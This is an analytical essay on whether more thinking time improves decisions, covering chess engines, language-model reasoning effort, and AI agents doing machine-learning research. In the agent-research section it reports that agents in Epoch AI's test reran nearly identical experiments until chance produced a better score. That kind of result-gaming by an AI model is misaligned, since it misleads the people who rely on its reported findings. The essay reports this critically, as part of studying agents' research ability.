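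Threads lose efficiency because they work on parts of the search that a single thread would have skipped. The loss is smaller in larger searches. With 64 threads and the largest search budget the project tested, Stockfish had to examine about twice as many positions as a single thread to play equally well. The project extrapolated these results to the far longer games of computer championships and predicted an efficiency of 80% or more with over 300 threads. Nobody has confirmed that prediction with matches of that length.

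Copies that work separately and then vote do much worse. Alsakka trained several networks independently and had each choose a move. When they all agreed, their move matched Stockfish's best move 94% of the time, compared with 37% when they all disagreed. The level of agreement was a useful sign of how far to trust the answer. But the majority vote never played better than the best single network, because the networks tended to make the same mistakes. Stockfish's threads avoid much of this problem because they share what they find during the search.

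## 2024 to 2026: language models given longer to reason

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Since 2024, AI companies have trained models to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and many now let users choose how much reasoning to allow. The model is the same at every setting, so allowing more reasoning is like giving a chess engine more time. More reasoning usually improves the answers, but it makes them worse on some questions, and each doubling often helps less than the last.

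### One long chain or many attempts

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of using extra computation. The computation is sequential when later steps build on earlier ones, as in a longer chain of reasoning, and parallel when a model makes several separate attempts at the same question.

Only sequential reasoning counts as serial thinking time. It includes checking and revising, because a model can correct a mistake only after making it. In one of the paper's examples, a model counts two r's in "raspberry". When the researchers stop it from finishing and add the word "Wait", it rereads the question and counts three.

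Running 64 attempts in parallel takes 64 times as much computation as running one, but the user waits only about as long as the slowest attempt takes. The system then needs a way to choose among the answers, such as a majority vote or a second program that scores them.

If a model answers a question correctly in 60% of attempts and gives the same wrong answer in the rest, a majority vote over 25 independent attempts is right 85% of the time. If only 40% of attempts are correct, the vote is right 15% of the time. Voting therefore reduces random errors but reinforces built-in ones, as longer thinking does in the drift-diffusion model.

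### The first results, from o1 and s1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, the model that popularised long reasoning. OpenAI tested it on the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high school students, and plotted its accuracy against the logarithm of the computation it used. According to ARC Prize, which runs puzzle tests for AI, the relationship was roughly a straight line, so each doubling of computation added about the same number of percentage points. o1 took 70 hours on 400 of ARC Prize's puzzles, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o took 30 minutes.

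OpenAI also reported how much o1 gained from a vote of 64 attempts.

| Test | One attempt | Vote of 64 |
|---|---:|---:|
| AIME 2024 | 74.4% | 83.3% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 77.3% | 78.0% |
| Physics questions only | 92.8% | 94.2% |
| Chemistry questions only | 64.7% | 65.6% |
| Biology questions only | 69.2% | 68.4% |

Making 64 attempts instead of one doubles the computation six times, so voting added about 1.5 points per doubling in mathematics and almost nothing in science. Voting probably helped so little in science because o1 often repeated the same wrong answer across attempts.

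A better way of choosing among attempts helps more. o1 reached 93% on the AIME when a program trained to score answers chose among 1,000 attempts. OpenAI also trained a version of o1 for a programming olympiad that allowed 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points when a selector picked the submissions and 156 when they were picked at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selector, it scored 362, above the gold medal threshold, because its attempts included correct programs that the selector could not reliably identify.

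Muennighoff and colleagues wanted to reproduce the effect of longer reasoning as simply as possible. They trained an existing model with 32 billion parameters for 26 minutes on 1,000 worked solutions. They cut the model's reasoning short by inserting the marker that ends it, and prolonged it by replacing that marker with "Wait" whenever the model produced it.

Forcing the model to continue raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%. With 30 questions, that means 17 correct answers instead of 15, a difference that could be luck. The gains flattened by the sixth forced continuation, and forcing the model to continue too often could send it into repetitive loops.

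The researchers also let the original model, without the extra training, vote over up to 64 attempts. It never matched the model with the extra training, and they concluded that sequential reasoning works better than parallel attempts. But the two models had different training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of sequential reasoning. A fair test would give one model the same amount of computation for sequential reasoning as for parallel attempts.

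### Models from 2026 at several settings

Current models offer settings, usually called effort levels, with names like "low", "high" and "max". The table shows how much some models gained from higher effort. The last column gives the average gain, in percentage or index points, for each doubling of the amount of text generated.

| Model and test | Effort | Text generated | Score | Gain per doubling |
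|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra, mixed index | low to medium | 1.8 times | 43 to 52 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra, mixed index | medium to max | 3.0 times | 52 to 57 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, earlier version of the index | low to max | 11 times | 58 to 66 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, eight reasoning tests | 25 to 100 | 2.5 times | 67.1 to 76.3 | 7 |
| GLM-5.3, coding | high to max | 1.5 times | 31.4 to 34.5 | 5 |

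The figures for OpenAI's Astra come from *GPT-6 Astra*, a page by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, whose index combines tests of knowledge, science, coding and office work. Artificial Analysis (2026) also measured Anthropic's Fable. The other two rows are the developers' own results, as cited in *Exstill* (2026). A point means something different on each test, so comparing rows doesn't show which model gains most from reasoning.

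The two Astra rows can be compared with each other, and they show diminishing returns. Astra took 3.1 minutes per task at low effort, 6.6 at medium and 19.2 at max. Each doubling of actual time added about 8 points between low and medium effort, and about 3 between medium and max.

A better model often helps more than more time to reason, as was true of newer versions of Stockfish. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on a computer-use test in about 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) found that Astra and Fable 5.1 had the same index score at max effort, although Astra generated a third as much text.

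This difference appears even in tic-tac-toe. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) measured how often two small models chose an optimal move against a perfect opponent.

| Effort | GPT-5 nano, optimal moves | GPT-5 nano, tokens per move | GPT-5 mini, optimal moves | GPT-5 mini, tokens per move |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 73% | 1,055 | 76% | 351 |
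| Medium | 84% | 3,527 | 89% | 763 |
| High | 88% | 7,248 | 92% | 1,899 |

GPT-5 mini at medium effort played better than nano at low effort while generating less text. Both models gained less from the second increase in effort than from the first, but they were already close to perfect after the first.

### Full benchmarks and models that have stopped improving

A benchmark score can't rise above 100%, so gains must eventually shrink even if the model keeps improving. This would happen, for example, if each doubling of thinking time doubled the model's odds of answering correctly.

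| Doublings of time | Odds of a correct answer | Accuracy | Gain in points |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50.0% | – |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 80.0% | 13.3 |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 88.9% | 8.9 |
| 4 | 16 to 1 | 94.1% | 5.2 |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 97.0% | 2.9 |

The gain in accuracy falls by more than four fifths, although the improvement in odds is constant. A chess player who gained 120 Elo points per doubling against an unchanging opponent would have the same expected scores. Draws similarly make the progress of strong engines harder to see.

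Comparing odds instead of accuracy partly corrects for this limit. From low to medium effort, GPT-5 mini wrote about twice as much text, and its odds of an optimal move in tic-tac-toe rose 2.5-fold. From medium to high, it wrote 2.5 times as much text, but its odds rose only 1.5-fold. Its returns therefore seem to have diminished even after this correction, although the margins of error for medium and high overlap.

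The mix of questions also affects the curve. If a test has equal numbers of questions that take a model one, two, four and eight minutes to solve, each doubling of time lets the model solve one more group, so accuracy rises in a straight line against the logarithm of time. Accuracy stops rising after eight minutes because the test has no harder questions. A straight line like o1's may therefore depend as much on the exam's mix of questions as on the model.

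The best way to check whether a test is too easy to show further gains is to try a harder one. When Muennighoff and colleagues prolonged their model's reasoning, its score on an easier set of mathematics problems barely moved, from 92.6% to 93.0%, while its score on the harder AIME rose by 7 points. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model scored 97.5% on the oldest version of the puzzles at both high and max effort. On the next version, max effort raised its score from 88.3% to 90.4%. On the newest version, a set of unfamiliar games with no instructions, it scored only 30% at high effort.

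Two months later, Astra saturated even the newest test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports its scores in two setups. In the standard setup, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, while in the other it also kept its earlier reasoning from one step to the next.

| Effort | Notes only | Earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
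| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Nearly every score in the last column is close to 100%, so effort seems to make no difference there. With notes only, the same model on the same games gained 45 points between low effort and max. Keeping the earlier reasoning helped far more than any increase in effort. It also made Astra about 3.7 times faster, presumably because the model no longer had to repeat the same work. How much serial thinking time helps on a long task therefore depends on whether earlier reasoning carries over or has to be restarted repeatedly.

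A test still has room for higher scores if a model's score levels off well below the maximum and other models do better. Astra scored only 69% on the business workflows in the index and 59% on a set of command-line tasks, so a lack of room for higher scores doesn't explain why its index score leveled off. The tasks it failed may need far more reasoning than "max" allows, or knowledge that Astra lacks.

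### Chess at different reasoning settings

Chess ratings have no fixed maximum and allow rough comparisons between language models and people. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) first had more than 50 models play 30 games each against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. Most could not beat it consistently, often because they failed to follow the instructions for making a move. In games against a weakened chess engine, OpenAI's o3, one of the best models, reached a rating of about 758 at low effort, slightly above the average player on Chess.com.

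More reasoning improved the models' moves. When Kolasani and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, from low to medium, its blunder rate fell from 11.2% of moves to 4.2%, and it found the engine's best move 19.5% of the time, up from 10.8%. Against the random opponent, raising effort from low to high increased models' scores by up to 20 percentage points.

Running several copies of a model in parallel helped much less. Kolasani and colleagues had three or five copies of o4-mini at low effort propose actions, and one copy at medium effort choose among them. The team did slightly better than the medium-effort copy alone with three proposers, and slightly worse with five. Each result comes from only about 30 games, but both fit Alsakka's finding that chess networks voting together tend to make the same mistakes.

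The way a test presents the game can matter more than effort. At low effort, o4-mini scored 73% against the random opponent when it had to request the board and the list of legal moves, and 97% when it received them automatically. Ratings can also differ widely between tests. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists GPT-5.5 at medium effort as the new leader on LLM Chess, with a rating of 1532. The same model at the same setting has a rating of 464 on chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, only slightly above the random player's 400. The two sites use different rating scales, and chessbenchllm provides no list of legal moves and ends the game after two consecutive illegal attempts.

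Ratings within one test are more informative. These are chessbenchllm's results for five models.

| Model | None or minimal | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-oss-120b | – | 188 | 516 | 681 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 328 | 649 | 1866 | 1755 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 103 | 523 | 464 | 378 | 501 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 1225 | 1507 | 1587 | 1495 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 1864 | 1996 | – |

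Most models played only 10 to 80 games at each setting, so their ratings have margins of error of roughly 100 to 250 points, but the largest differences are too big to be due to chance. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gained about 1,200 points between low and medium effort, at ten times the cost per game. That is about 365 points per doubling of cost, more than the 300 or so that Houdini gained at its fastest speeds. At high effort, the cost nearly doubled with no sign of improvement.

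The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b gained about 270 points per doubling of cost between low and medium effort, and about 90 between medium and high. The second gain is within the margin of error. Some of the improvement came from making fewer illegal moves, as the share of its moves that were legal at the first attempt rose from 95% to 99%.

GPT-5.5 gained about 420 points when reasoning was turned on, but higher reasoning settings added nothing more, although the recorded cost per game rose about eightfold from low to extra high. Its score stayed near 500, while other models reach 2,000 on the same test, so the limit lies in the model or in how it handles the test.

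The first bit of reasoning may help so much because models have little else to rely on in an unfamiliar position. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found that models at their lowest reasoning settings played worse as positions became less familiar. Except in very familiar positions, they struggled to do better than choosing legal moves at random, partly because they often tried illegal ones.

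Longer reasoning may also let a model consider more continuations. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructed the possible moves that models considered during a game tournament. gpt-oss-120b considered more moves and won more often at high effort than at medium effort. The paper calls this causal evidence that search improves play. Higher effort did help, but some of the gain may have come from checking the rules or judging positions more carefully, which a longer chain of reasoning also allows.

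Training on chess can still help more than extra reasoning. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) describes a language model that learned from the results of chess searches in seven rounds of training. Its rating rose from 1782 to 2697, more than 450 points above the best general model in the comparison, even though the general models used high reasoning effort.

### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

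Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks on which models become less accurate as they reason for longer. In the simplest task, the model has to count the fruits in a prompt that mentions an apple and an orange alongside irrelevant mathematics or computer code. Claude Opus 4 almost always correctly answered two when it did little or no reasoning. When it reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with irrelevant mathematics and to about 80% with irrelevant code. The researchers found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests.

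The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In one experiment they asked for a particular amount of reasoning. In the other they specified no amount, collected five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. With no amount specified, DeepSeek R1's accuracy on the fruit questions with the most distractions fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest. Its accuracy did not fall this way when the researchers asked for a particular amount. On logic puzzles, most models' longer answers were less accurate when no amount was specified, but several models improved when the researchers asked for more reasoning.

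When the model chooses how long to make its answers, comparing them has the same problem as comparing champions' quick and slow moves. All five answers are to the same question, but an attempt that goes wrong early may run long because the model keeps finding contradictions, so the length can be a result of the error instead of its cause. Setting the length avoids this, but the researchers did so partly with phrases such as "think harder", which may suggest that a trivial question is difficult. Claude Opus 4's decline on the fruit questions is harder to dismiss because it appeared in both experiments.

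Gema and colleagues read the models' reasoning to find out what went wrong. Some models tried to use everything in the prompt, and their reasoning included the simple answer partway through but then returned to the distractions. OpenAI's o3 was less affected by distractions but tended to treat easy questions as famous hard ones. When the researchers worded the counting task like a well-known paradox, o3 did better with more distractions, perhaps because the distractions made the paradox harder to recognise.

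In a grade-prediction task, longer reasoning led language models away from sensible first assumptions towards plausible but irrelevant factors. Showing them a few worked examples largely fixed this. Without the examples, the language models resemble the expert with misleading knowledge in the drift-diffusion model.

A language model may also write more without doing much more work on the difficult parts. It computes each token in a series of layers, and for an easy token its prediction settles in the early ones. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) proposes measuring effort by the share of tokens whose prediction keeps changing until the later layers.

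Training can reduce the problem. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) studied models that answer questions about sound. An untrained model's accuracy fell sharply as its reasoning grew longer. After training that rewarded good reasoning as well as correct answers, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%. A version that also penalised needless reasoning reached 77.1% with only 35 to 40 tokens.

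Gema and colleagues tested models released by mid-2025, and it is unclear from later results whether newer models still fail on such tasks. Several models from 2026 have slightly lower chess ratings at their highest settings, but these drops are all within the margins of error. The clearest recent drop is Astra's on ARC Prize's games, where it scored 35.2% with no reasoning and 17.5% at low effort when it could keep only its notes. ARC Prize doesn't explain the drop, but it disappeared when Astra kept its earlier reasoning. This suggests that the drop came from losing that reasoning between steps rather than from the reasoning itself.

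## 2024 to 2026: whether faster AI researchers would decide better

Most of the tests on which language models gained from longer reasoning had known answers or a clear winner. Machine-learning researchers have to choose which experiment to run next without knowing what it will show, and they call skill at this "research taste". An AI system that thought 30 times as fast as a person could make the same choices in a thirtieth of the time, or do 30 times as much thinking about each one in the same time. Writers on AI disagree about how much either would help. Recent tests of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) provide some evidence, but few varied how much time the agents had.

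### Speed, quality and waiting for results

The main argument for speed is that discoveries build on one another. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, points out that nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. A faster thinker gets through such a series sooner, while adding people may not help. His chess example is a 1999 internet game in which Kasparov beat a team called The World, with about 5,000 people voting on a typical move. Yudkowsky later noted that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's discussions, which makes the example much weaker.

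Yudkowsky thinks extra computing power achieves least when it runs more minds, more when it runs larger or faster ones, and most when it runs better-designed ones. He thinks that no number of chimpanzees could match a human's intellectual work, and that sped-up humans would not be superintelligent. In another of his chess examples, better programming outweighed faster hardware. Deep Rybka 3 had a fifth of Deep Blue's computing power but was rated about 500 points higher, though on a different list.

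The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster, while a quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom argued that a quality superintelligence could solve some problems that are practically beyond a speed superintelligence, though either could eventually build the other.

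Some people use chess to argue that even huge increases in computing power achieve little. A post on the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, shows that the ratings of chess programs rose in a straight line for over 30 years while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. The post uses this to argue against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever smarter machines.

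But when Elo rises in a straight line, the odds of winning grow exponentially. At 100 points per doubling, ten times the computing power multiplies the odds against a fixed opponent by almost 7. Nobody knows whether research progress behaves more like the rating or the odds. Yudkowsky cites the chess pattern along with others that look different, such as chip-making, where exponentially more investment produced exponentially faster chips, and concludes that no single curve applies to all of them.

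Others argue that experiments limit research more than thinking does. Yudkowsky accepts this for some fields, and writes that astronomers who thought twice as fast would just be "twice as frustrated about telescope time". He thinks most fields are different, because a lab that closes overnight so its researchers can sleep must be limited more by their time than by its instruments.

In AI research, the scarce resource is computing power, or compute. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers need compute to find out which ideas work, and that compute is useless without ideas worth testing.

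### What a thirtyfold speedup could achieve

A made-up example shows how these positions fit together. A human researcher thinks for one day before each experiment, and one experiment in ten succeeds. An AI researcher has the same knowledge and judgement but thinks 30 times as fast. If it thinks k times as much per decision as the human, it can make 30/k times as many decisions in the same time.

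The example also needs a rule for how much thinking improves a decision. Suppose that 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten, as on the Elo scale:

odds of success = (1/9) · 10^(gain/400)

If returns are steady, each doubling of thinking time adds 100 points, roughly what people gain in chess. If returns diminish, the first doubling adds 100 points and each later one adds 30% less than the one before. Nobody has measured research decisions this way, so the numbers only illustrate the reasoning.

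If experiments are free and give instant results, the human can run 30 in 30 days. The table shows what the AI researcher can do in the same period.

| Thinking per decision | Experiments | Success rate, steady returns | Success rate, diminishing returns | Successes, steady returns | Successes, diminishing returns |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Same as the human (k = 1) | 900 | 10% | 10% | 90 | 90 |
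| 4 times as much (k = 4) | 225 | 26% | 23% | 59 | 51 |
| 30 times as much (k = 30) | 30 | 65% | 35% | 20 | 11 |

Making the same decisions sooner is clearly better here than thinking more about each one, even with steady returns. Thinking 30 times as much raises the success rate only 6.5-fold, which doesn't make up for running a thirtieth as many experiments. The AI researcher should think even less than the human does, because halving its thinking would double the number of experiments and cut the success rate only from 10% to about 6%.

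The results change if each experiment takes a day and the researcher has to wait for it to finish before thinking about the next one. In 30 days, the AI researcher then runs 30/(1 + k/30) experiments and the human runs 15.

| Researcher | Experiments | Successes, steady returns | Successes, diminishing returns |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human | 15 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| AI, k = 1 | 29 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| AI, k = 4 | 26 | 6.9 | 6.0 |
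| AI, k = 30 | 15 | 9.8 | 5.3 |

The number of successes now less than doubles when the AI researcher makes the same decisions sooner, because it spends nearly all its time waiting. Of the three options, k = 30 is best if returns are steady, and k = 4 is best if they diminish.

If each experiment takes ten days, k = 30 is best in both cases. With steady returns, the AI researcher then has 6.5 times as many successes as the human, and with diminishing returns, 3.5 times as many. Making the same decisions sooner would add only about 10%. The slower the experiments, the more the value of a speedup depends on whether extra thought improves the choice of experiment.

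Real laboratories run many experiments at once, so they may run out of compute before time. This also favours longer thinking, since a researcher who can run only 30 experiments a month gains nothing from 900 ideas.

Tadepalli uses a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which more of one input can partly make up for a lack of the other:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Under the formula, thirty times as much labour with the same compute gives about 6.5 times as much progress. In the example with a one-day wait, making the same decisions sooner could at most double progress. The formula has a single term for labour, so it doesn't show how much of the gain would come from better decisions and how much from more decisions.

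### Faster progress at Anthropic

Some of the speedup may already be happening. The nonprofit evaluator METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

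The estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", defined as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra says that if faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop research from accelerating further. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

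Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration comes from AI. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. Accounting for this extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but Tadepalli's argument is about the compute for research experiments.

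The acceleration is evidence against the strongest version of the bottleneck argument, in which experiments limit the pace and more labour hardly helps. But it doesn't show that AI has improved research decisions, because AI agents could double the pace by writing code faster and starting experiments sooner, even if people chose the same experiments as before. The finding about diminishing returns also concerns the research effort as a whole, not how much a single decision improves with each doubling of thinking time.

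### Giving people and agents more hours

RE-Bench, released in 2024, compared human experts and AI agents on seven machine-learning engineering tasks. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. When both had two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, they scored twice as high as the agents.

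The experts therefore seemed to gain more from extra time, but both they and the agents split the 32 hours across separate attempts. The human result at 32 hours was the best of several eight-hour attempts, so it measures the value of trying again more than the value of working longer on one attempt. Only the experts' improvement between two and eight hours could reflect longer continuous work, and they spent some of that time writing code and running experiments.

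Later tests gave agents longer runs. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent based on GPT-5 had up to 24 hours for each of five research tasks. It stopped improving after about nine hours, and only 1 of its 15 runs beat the method it started with. That run also beat the human researchers' solution. In *InnovatorBench*, agents took more than 11 hours to reach their best results, and the researchers saw signs of impatience and poor use of resources. The hours in both tests included waiting for experiments, so they don't measure how much the agents gained from thinking.

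The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as a recent one they had not seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Human researchers had devised that method, in which a model learns from its own previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after allowing for its slower training, and Fable's did not help.

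Both agents also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Extra experiments can therefore make an agent's results look better without improving its decisions, whereas a chess engine can't raise its rating by replaying a game and reporting only the best result. Owen and Bye gave both agents the same budget, so their results don't show how either would perform with a larger or smaller one.

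### Six days on an unpublished question

The most detailed evidence about how agents use time comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about controlling the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when new data differ from what a model expects. Each agent had five days, later extended to six, with $3,000 to spend on the model and processors for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers.

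The agents did nearly all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, because the data were poorly chosen and the conclusions didn't follow from the results.

Neither agent used the time as a careful researcher would. The one working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, often based on small tests with artificial data. It then spent the remaining days refining a paper in which it argued that no good method existed. Both left more than half of their model budgets unspent.

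An agent can read and edit a paper hundreds of times in a few hours. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models trained on human writing don't account for this when they plan. In terms of the worked example, the agents had a large speedup and used it mostly to decide sooner.

The experiment varied time only through the one-day extension. The persona agent spent nine hours of the extension testing a new method, which failed. The other agent submitted another draft, which its own reviewing program again rated a "Weak Reject". Kirgis and colleagues conclude that more time would have produced "a longer paper with the same central limitations".

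That may be right, but an agent that leaves most of its budget unused doesn't show how much it would gain from using the rest, just as a chess player who moves instantly with an hour on the clock doesn't show that thinking is useless. The original papers had also taken months of work, so the comparison did not give people and agents equal time.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, in a setup that told the agent to continue whenever it stopped early. The agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with almost 100 hours left. It had used most of the money by the time it began testing its preferred method on a larger scale, and its paper had many of the same faults. Forcing the agent to continue did not make it use its resources well.

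### Does thinking improve research taste?

AI researchers have long expected research taste to be harder to automate than engineering, and those interviewed for Owen (2024), *Automation of AI R&D*, said the same of coming up with ideas. According to The Decoder, Anthropic was saying by June 2026 that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about research direction. But this figure doesn't show how good the AI's decisions are, or how much the remaining human decisions matter.

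Agents that choose their own research questions do careful but unexciting work. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five papers that such agents wrote and two other AI models reviewed. The table gives the average scores out of 5.

| Quality | Gemini 4 Argon | Muse Wonder |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correctness | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Research question | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Novelty | 3.0 | 2.2 |
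| Generality | 2.6 | 2.0 |

In 19 of the 20 reviews, the reviewing model rated the paper's main answer as partly predictable from the study's design. An experiment with a predictable answer is a poor choice even if the agent carries it out perfectly. But AI reviewers may themselves be poor judges of which experiments are worth running, so these scores are weaker evidence than the human reviews in the study by Kirgis and colleagues.

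In that study, the original researchers for both papers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But one of them observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded them. In the experiment by Moxley and colleagues, by contrast, chess players usually improved on the first move they mentioned. A chess player who sees that a move loses a piece has good reason to reject it, whereas the agents often rejected promising ideas after weak tests. More time won't correct this mistake if an agent repeats it with every idea.

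Two pilot runs, which no outside expert graded, allow only a rough comparison between agents with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature and wrote much worse papers, but it made the same kinds of mistakes in judgement. Reasoning thus improved the literature review and writing more clearly than it improved the decisions.

The agents may have had some of the judgement they needed without using it. Their reviewing program flagged the hand-picked data and unsupported conclusions, as the human experts later did, and never accepted a draft. The agents added caveats instead of starting again. A chess engine's evaluation function directly determines which move its search selects, but these agents could ignore their own evaluation. An agent that acted on such reviews might gain more from extra thinking. However, the program never had a good paper to review, so it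 might have rejected one of those too.

Research taste includes knowing when to give up on an idea as well as choosing the right one. In Epoch AI's test, the newer model Fable 5.1 had probably seen the human researchers' method in its training data. It tried to use the method but abandoned it after several experiments failed. An early failure may mean that the idea is bad or that the researcher tested it incorrectly, and more thought can help only if it lets the researcher tell which.

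None of these studies measured how much taste improves with thought alone. A direct test could use experiments that researchers have finished but not yet published. A person who had not worked on the experiments, or a model that had not seen the results, would choose the most promising one after a minute of thought, again after ten minutes and again after two hours, without running anything. Comparing the choices with the results would show how much the choices improve with each doubling of thinking time.

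### How research differs from chess

A chess engine has a fixed goal. Some AI research does too, such as training a small language model in less time, and agents have already beaten human experts at such tasks. Chess is a better guide to this work than to open-ended research, where researchers must also decide what would count as an answer. If they choose the wrong standard, more thinking can't reliably improve their decisions.

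An engine can also try out moves with very little computation, because the rules determine exactly what position follows each one. A researcher has to guess what an experiment will show, and the guesses become less reliable as the plan grows longer. If each prediction is right 80% of the time, a plan that depends on five of them works out as expected only 33% of the time. Looking further ahead should therefore help less in research than in chess, unless more thought also improves the individual predictions.

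AI research has no opponent, which affects the value of extra thinking time in two opposite ways. A failed experiment usually wastes only time and compute, while a single mistake can lose a chess game, so trying many ideas quickly makes more sense in research when experiments need little of either. But strong chess engines gain little from extra time partly because their opponents can hold a draw. No opponent can neutralise a better training method, so engines' small gains may understate what a strong AI researcher could gain from more thought.

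Perhaps the most important difference from chess, in AI research as in medicine, is that thinking can't supply missing information. Yudkowsky uses theoretical mathematics as an example of a field that depends only on how fast people think, but much of what machine learning researchers need to know comes from experiments that nobody has run yet.

Experiments also provide the feedback that improves taste. Kahneman and Klein argued that experts develop reliable intuition through practice with quick, clear results. A faster AI researcher might therefore learn more from 30 quick experiments than from thinking 30 times as long about one. The worked example leaves out this learning because it keeps the researcher's knowledge fixed, just as a chess engine's knowledge stays fixed in a match between copies of it.
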